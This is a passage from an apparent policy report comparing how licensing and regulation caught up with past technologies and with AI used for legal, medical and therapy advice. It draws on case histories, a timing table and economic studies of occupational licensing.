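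Clinicians also use unapproved AI tools. In a survey of American health workers that the publisher Wolters Kluwer released in January 2026, about 40% had come across unauthorised AI tools at work, and nearly 20% had used one. A hospital can forbid such tools, much as it can refuse a doctor privileges for an operation, but the ban is harder to enforce because doctors can use the tools on their own phones. Banning a tool without supplying an approved one probably just hides its use, and patients' details may go to a company that has no contract with the hospital.

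### Why the rules miss general chatbots

Licensing law leaves patients free to treat themselves, with or without a chatbot, and places few limits on the chatbot's maker. A general chatbot answers questions on every subject, and its maker does not present it as a doctor. It cannot issue a prescription, order a test or bill an insurer, which are the acts that usually require a licence.

The therapy laws share this limit because they depend largely on what a company designs its product for or claims about it. A company that leaves the word "therapist" out of its advertising can therefore sell a chatbot that discusses a user's depression for hours, while a company that builds a specialised product, tests it in a trial and describes it accurately faces a ban.

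The same gap exists within a single company, Doctronic. By the time it applied to Utah, its free chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations about health without needing a waiver. The agreement does not apply to the company's other services. Utah therefore has doctors checking whether the software should renew a patient's blood-pressure pills, but not the free chatbot's answers about chest pain.

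Defining medical practice to include all health advice from software would close this gap, but it would also cover search engines and health websites, and courts might strike it down as a restriction on speech. Rules for the product would work better. A state could require the maker of any chatbot with millions of users to ensure that it directs people with signs of a stroke or suicidal intent to emergency help, publish how often it fails to do so, and let outside researchers check. Lawsuits such as the Raines' could have a similar effect because they treat a chatbot as a product whose maker is liable for defects, even if no one called it a therapist.

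## How long the cases took, and why they differed

Some technologies were covered by a binding rule before anyone had used them, while others went without one for decades. Times in the table are measured from first use, and the last column shows whether the rules slowed the technology, redirected it, or left people to use it without safeguards.

| Case | First use | First harm | First rule | General coverage | Years to first rule; to general coverage | Outcome |
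|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers and engineers | 1807 | 1816 | 1826 | 1852 | 19; 45 | Redirected |
| Factory boilers | Early 1800s | No clear date | 1890s (operators), 1908 (boilers) | No clear date | About 90; unknown | Redirected |
| Electric wiring | 1881–82 | 1881 | 1881 (insurers), 1915 (state exam) | No clear date | 0 or 33; unknown | Redirected |
| X-ray operators | 1896 | 1896 | 1964 | 1979–95 | 68; 83–99 | Used without safeguards |
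| Software engineering | 1954 | 1985 | 1998 | Never | 44; none | Carried on without a licence |
| Auditing by computer | 1954 | 1973 | 1974 | 1974 | 20; 20 | Redirected |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | 1988 | 1990 | 1992 | No clear date | 4; unknown | Used without safeguards |
| Telemedicine across state lines | Mid-1990s | None recorded | Existing licence laws | Existing licence laws | 0; 0 | Slowed, later partly redirected |
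| Controlled drugs prescribed online | Late 1990s | 2001 | 2008 | 2008 | About 10; about 10 | Outside the rules, then redirected |
| Legal-document software | 1985 | None documented | 1999 | Not reached | 14; none | Redirected |
| Online colleges | 1990s | 2008–10 | 1992 | 1992 | 0; 0 | Slowed until 2006 |
| Lawyers' use of AI | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | Not reached | Under 1; none | Redirected, with continuing errors |
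| AI therapy | 2022 | 2025 (alleged) | 2025 | Not reached | About 3; none | Special products barred, general chatbots outside the rules |
| Prescribing by AI | 2026 | None serious reported | 2025 | Not reached | 0; none | Redirected |
| Legal and medical advice from general chatbots | 2022 | 2025 | None | None | 4 so far | Outside the rules |

Some entries depend on what counts as adaptation. Wiring had rules from the start if an insurer's condition counts as binding, but the first state exam for electricians came after 33 years. The entry for software engineers is 44 years, based on the Texas licence of 1998, but so few of them were licensed that "never" would be almost as fair. The entries leave out accreditation because a university may teach a subject without it, although it took 54 years for electrical engineering and 24 for computer science.

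Among the eleven cases before AI, the median wait for a first rule was 14 years. Only six reached general coverage at an identifiable date. In five of those six, either a single national rule provided that coverage or every state already had a law that applied. Coverage of X-ray operators spread state by state and took 83 to 99 years.

The AI cases were bound to look quick, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and no wait for a rule can yet be much longer than four years. A use of AI that stays unregulated until 2060 would look the same today as the bottom row of the table. It is fairer to compare how many technologies had a rule within four years. Three of the four uses of AI did, against four of the eleven older technologies (wiring, keyhole surgery, telemedicine and online colleges). This is some evidence of a faster response, but there are very few cases, and the first rule for lawyers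 covered only one courtroom.

### Disasters, insurers and professions

Disasters often determined when a rule was adopted. The House agreed to the first steamboat Act only after the *Moselle* exploded, Massachusetts created its boiler board two years after the Brockton explosion, and auditors got their computer standard a year after investigators exposed the Equity Funding fraud. But X-rays burned people within months of their discovery and had killed at least 65 American workers by 1949, fifteen years before any state examined an operator. Those victims died one at a time, often years after exposure, so no single event pushed a legislature to act. The Therac-25 overdoses and the 737 MAX crashes did not lead to compulsory licences for programmers. Texas authorities, however, acted against doctors who consulted by telephone and against legal software with hardly any evidence of harm.

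Insurers made rules fastest because they paid for the losses and didn't need a vote. Boiler insurers were inspecting factories about 40 years before Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules. Congress had similar power over online colleges because it controlled student aid.

How long adaptation took also depended on whether the party with money at stake lost or gained from the technology. Hospitals stood to gain patients from keyhole surgery, and many let surgeons start performing it without training in it. Federal aid had held online colleges back, but after 2006 it paid for Ashford's growth.

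An organised profession can speed up a rule it expects to benefit from. Steamboat engineers formed associations in the 1840s and had their licence by 1852. Computer scientists were organised too, but the ACM opposed licensing software engineers, and only Texas had adopted it by 2012. X-ray technicians wanted licences but waited more than forty years after founding their national society, perhaps because the doctors who employed them would have lost cheap staff.

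Whether the law already reserved the work for licence holders explains more of the differences in timing. Telemedicine needed no new law, because a doctor already had to hold a licence in the patient's state. For boat engineers, X-ray operators and programmers, a legislature or board first had to create a licence, which took 44 to 68 years from the technology's first use.

Licensing did much less to control people who already held a licence, such as the surgeons who took up the laparoscope. Lawyers are a partial exception, since a judge wrote their first rule on AI within six months. He was reading their filings himself, whereas medical boards do not watch operations.

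Whether a tool reaches the public directly has little to do with how long a rule takes to arrive, but a good deal to do with what happens afterwards. Steamboat owners, surgeons and drug prescribers need something that an authority can withhold, such as a certificate, an operating room or a pharmacy's cooperation, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a lease does not. The rules clearly slowed only online colleges and telemedicine across state lines, where the provider was easy to identify and needed federal money or a state licence to operate.

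### What studies of hundreds of occupations found

Fifteen cases are too few to separate these explanations, because several usually apply at once. Economists have tested some of the explanations on many more occupations, but they studied occupations in general, not new technologies.

Carollo and colleagues measured each occupation's risk using federal descriptions of its tasks. Their index combines how serious an error would be with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions, so surgeons score high and barbers score low. An occupation one standard deviation riskier than average was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. It also tended to be regulated earlier than other occupations of the same age.

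States in 2020 tended to license work that was both risky and complex, to certify work that was complex but not risky, and to register work that was risky but not complex. By that pattern, a register suits a dangerous machine that is simple to run, and an exam suits work whose quality customers cannot judge. The index also fits the timing of the X-ray laws. After 1950, states extended health licences from doctors and nurses to technicians, who seldom work alone but can still do serious damage.

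The same data give strong evidence that organised professions make state regulation more likely. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including accountants, nurses, pharmacists and lawyers. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation was more than 20 percentage points higher. That chance had not been rising faster in those states beforehand, which makes it more likely that the associations caused the change.

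Civil engineers were an exception. Founding a state association made no difference for them, probably because the American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. The ACM opposed the software licence in much the same way about ninety years later. Founding a national association had no direct effect on state laws in any of the occupations, which may help explain why the X-ray technicians' national society achieved so little for so long.

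The number of practitioners also mattered. A licensing board costs a state roughly the same to set up whether it oversees two hundred people or twenty thousand, so states tended to regulate small occupations later. Carollo and colleagues estimate that, before 1940, doubling the number of people in an occupation raised a state's yearly chance of regulating it by about a third. A new technology starts with few specialists, so this is a plausible reason for the slow start of X-ray licensing. It does not explain the delay for programmers, who were numerous long before 1998.

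States also copied their neighbours. In the same period, a state whose neighbours had all regulated an occupation was more than twice as likely to follow in any given year. About a quarter of the occupations were first regulated in California, New York or Texas. The cases here fit that pattern. New York had the first X-ray operators' law and the first guidelines for keyhole surgery, and Texas had the first software licence and the first exemption for legal software.

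States almost always kept a licence requirement once they had one. Legislators directly repealed only a fraction of the few laws that disappeared. Courts struck down others, and some reached a built-in expiry date. Utah's pilots have such a date, as did the pandemic's telemedicine waivers. A temporary waiver is therefore unlikely to last, because it lapses and the licence requirement returns unless someone acts.

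### Protecting the public or protecting the trade

The older study, Law and Kim's *Specialization and Regulation* (2004), supports consumer protection as the explanation for licensing. It followed eleven occupations from 1880 to 1930, including physicians, dentists, barbers, plumbers and teachers. Law and Kim reasoned that if practitioners wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, the laws should have reduced the number of newcomers. They found this effect only for architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. In three of these four occupations, customers hired the practitioner directly and a mistake could do serious harm.

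Their closer look at medicine supports the same view. Rules that lengthened medical training reduced the number of new doctors the most. States with stricter rules had fewer deaths among infants and mothers and fewer from appendicitis, all cases where a doctor's skill could make a difference at the time. Their death rates from cancer and diabetes, which doctors could do little about, were no lower. Strict states may have been healthier for other reasons, but those reasons would have to affect deaths from appendicitis and not from cancer. Licensing did not raise doctors' incomes, but it did increase malpractice suits, apparently because it defined the standard of care more clearly. The ACM's task force feared the same result for programmers.

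Carollo and colleagues find both motives. For the same era, they used the settlement patterns of earlier European migrants to predict how many newcomers would enter each occupation in each state. Among occupations of the same size, states were more likely to regulate those that faced more of this competition. Consumer protection alone does not easily explain this, since a trade does not become more dangerous because immigrants join it. Customers may have found it harder to judge strangers with foreign training, which would support Law and Kim, but many of the early laws required citizenship, which does not measure skill.

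The two studies also differ on cities. Law and Kim found that urban states licensed occupations sooner, and took this as evidence for consumer protection, because people in a city cannot rely on a practitioner's local reputation. Carollo and colleagues found that urban states licensed slightly later before 1940, after controlling for the number of practitioners. The results probably differ because Law and Kim adjusted for practitioners per head, not their total number. A large urban state has more dentists to share the cost of a board, and Law and Kim would have attributed the effect of that advantage to urbanization. If so, the urban evidence for consumer protection is weaker than it looked, but the medical evidence is unaffected.

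Findings on licensing also differ by period. Kanazawa (2022), in *The efficiency of occupational licensing during the Gilded and Progressive eras*, notes that studies of those years mostly find licensing helped consumers, while most studies of recent licensing find that it mainly keeps competitors out. He adds that the effects vary widely between occupations, since a bad neurosurgeon is harder to spot than a bad barber and does far more damage. Carollo and colleagues found that licensing spread over time to less risky and less complex work, which would account for some of the change.

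Both studies are good evidence on which jobs become regulated and who pushes for it, but the case histories are still the better guide to how long regulation takes to follow a new invention.

### Will the professions hold AI back?

Allensworth, the law professor who counted the state boards, thinks they are badly placed to accept new technology. She told Marketplace that board members know their profession well but not the effects of regulation (*AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, 2025). She described a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals a facial recognition system that identified people barred from the premises. The state's board for alarm installers decided that he was installing alarms without a licence. By his account, getting one would have taken months, and competitors overtook him in the meantime.

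This is a single case told from one side, but it fits the wider record that boards act fastest against small, identifiable outsiders whose products come close to work the law already reserves for licensees. It is unclear whether the delay protected anyone. A face recognition system that wrongly identifies a parent as a sex offender can do harm, but an alarm installer's exam would not have tested for that.

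Stephanos Bibas, a federal judge, calls the bar a cartel and says that cheap legal help on a large scale would threaten many lawyers' livelihoods. He writes that in most other countries, people without a law degree provide much of the help that American law forbids such people to give.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change for broader reasons. They think large economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that better AI will not by itself get people the legal results they want for less money. The obstacles include the ban on unauthorised practice and the rules on who may own a law firm. The others, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the same title (2026), are that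 legal work is adversarial and that people make errors when they oversee AI. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can draft motions at no cost, both may file more of them.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says AI will probably lower the cost of simple tasks with no opposing party, such as drafting a will. It also warns that people can use capable chatbots for legal questions today partly because bar associations have not sued the companies that make them, and that such a suit might succeed.

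Change was slow in only some cases. Doctors took about twenty years to use X-rays consistently on broken bones, while surgeons moved to keyhole gallbladder operations in about five. No licensing law stood in the way of either. Surgeons moved faster because patients asked for the new operation and those who waited to offer it lost business. Slow adoption therefore need not come from licensing boards, and reforming them might not speed it up.

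Generative AI has so far spread more like the laparoscope. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of American workers using it on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. These surveys measure use, however, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing effects. For example, all lawyers could use a chatbot for research while clients' bills stayed the same.

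Licensing may also slow workers' moves into new jobs, rather than the spread of the technology. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that workers who lose their jobs to AI will take longer to find new ones if the growing occupations need a licence. It cites a study of robots in which looser licensing could offset more than 90% of the damage that automation did to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. The institute says the same mechanism applies to AI. That is plausible for a dismissed clerk who wants to become an electrician, but less clear for someone moving into computing, where few people need a licence.

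### Or go around them, or change them?

Allensworth also expects people to bypass the professions, and she mostly welcomes it. Anyone can ask ChatGPT for a contract, and it is hard for a bar to know whom to sue. She thinks many tasks will no longer count as practising law, just as the pandemic forced medical boards to accept telemedicine. The telemedicine comparison only partly supports her view, because most of the waivers lapsed within about three years.

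On this view, the professions lose customers without losing any legal battles. But this view applies only when customers can finish the job alone. A chatbot can write a will, but it cannot order a blood test, and a court will not let it argue a case. People who go around a profession also lose its protections. None of the views about AI accounts very well for customers who would have been better off with a lawyer but never find out.

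Others expect AI to become a tool that licensed people supervise. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that in medicine, law, finance and software, AI will do more of the writing and professionals will spend more time checking it. Hospitals organize this checking around a doctor's approval, and law firms organize it around liability. The prediction covers only work that an institution already has to check, and the paper says less checking is needed in informal communication, where most people encounter chatbots.

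Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, agrees that licensing requirements still apply, since a licensed doctor must prescribe and a licensed engineer must sign off on a bridge. But he asks what the signature means when a model did much of the thinking. He also expects trouble because the limited number of licence holders will keep prices up while the cost of the work collapses.

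Lovén suggests narrower credentials. One would certify a person to use AI for a particular task, another would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output he signs, and a third would have auditors certify the whole process. He points to aviation, where pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft in addition to their licence. New York's fifteen supervised gallbladder operations followed much the same idea, with hospitals in charge. A lawyer who uses AI at home has no equivalent supervisor, and Lovén does not say who would take on that role.

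Lovett argues that strong regulation, failures that cause visible catastrophes, and powerful professional associations, all of which also appear in the cases, should slow the replacement of people by AI. Lovett therefore expects replacement to take longer in medicine and engineering. Medicine fits this expectation, but engineering fits it only where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal, as it does for bridges.

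Supervision has also worked poorly when supervisors had little reason to look closely, as with the steamboat inspectors of 1838. The later phases of Utah's pilots could have the same problem.

### Comparing AI use in licensed and unlicensed jobs

A direct test of whether licensing slows the use of AI would compare how much people use it in licensed and unlicensed jobs with similar tasks. No published study seems to have done this, so claims that licensing has this effect are based on reasoning and on evidence from older technologies.

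The nearest evidence comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which sorted conversations with Anthropic's Claude by the kind of job they resembled. Computing accounted for 37% of them. Use was highest for jobs that need about a bachelor's degree and fell for those that need the longest training, such as physicians. Few computing workers hold a licence and most health practitioners do, but this doesn't show that licensing caused the difference in use. Programmers took to AI early because it was good at code, and much of medicine is physical work. The data also came only from the winter of 2024–25 and left out business accounts.

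Even the basic fact is uncertain, because the conversations do not show who was asking. Handa and colleagues note that a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner. A licensing study would need to tell these apart, because the dietitian's use is professional and the other person's goes around the profession.

Henseke used face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, which identified each worker's job. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3% to about a quarter across countries. Workers used it more when it could do more of their tasks. That link was stronger for people with degrees, more abstract work, or a say in how their workplace ran. Many licensed professionals fit that description, so they may well use AI more than the average worker, regardless of their licensing boards' views.

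Forecasts cannot fill the gap. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) had an AI model score how much of each task AI could do, first in principle and then in practice. It instructed the model to get the second score by lowering the first to allow for licensing and other barriers. Any penalty for licensed jobs in the second score is therefore an assumption built into the method.

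Some states license X-ray technologists and others, such as Missouri, do not, so a survey could compare how technologists use AI in the two groups of states. Labour economists have made similar comparisons on other questions. In *Licensure as a Credential*, Blair and Chung (2024) found that licensed workers had more protection from unemployment in the last two recessions, a difference of 0.8 to 1 percentage point. If licences protect workers from AI in the same way, the effect should appear in similar data.

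### Where the comparison is weak

Most of the cases are American, and the United States leaves licensing largely to the states. A country with one national regulator might never have a delay like the 83-year wait for X-ray operators, but it would also have no neighbouring states to compare. Rules also differ between countries. English law, for instance, is much looser than American law about who may give legal advice.

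Findings about licensing in one country may not apply in others. Hartley and Kleiner found that countries with more licensing tend to have lower output per person, weaker rule of law and less control of corruption. They do not conclude that licensing caused these differences, and suggest that heavy licensing is often one part of a generally restrictive system. A slow response to technology in such a country could have many causes besides its licensing boards.

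Several cases are also well known because something went wrong. Steamboats exploded, and the Therac-25 killed patients. Technologies that professions adopted without accidents or lawsuits leave few documents, so the table probably makes disasters look more common than they were. It may also make professions look slower, because nobody records response times for cases where no response was needed.

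Few of the cases have a proper comparison with what would have happened without the rule. For steamboats, the comparison was a projection of the earlier trend, and nobody seems to have made one for X-ray operators. The telemedicine waivers came closest to an experiment, but the studies of them counted visits and didn't measure patients' health.
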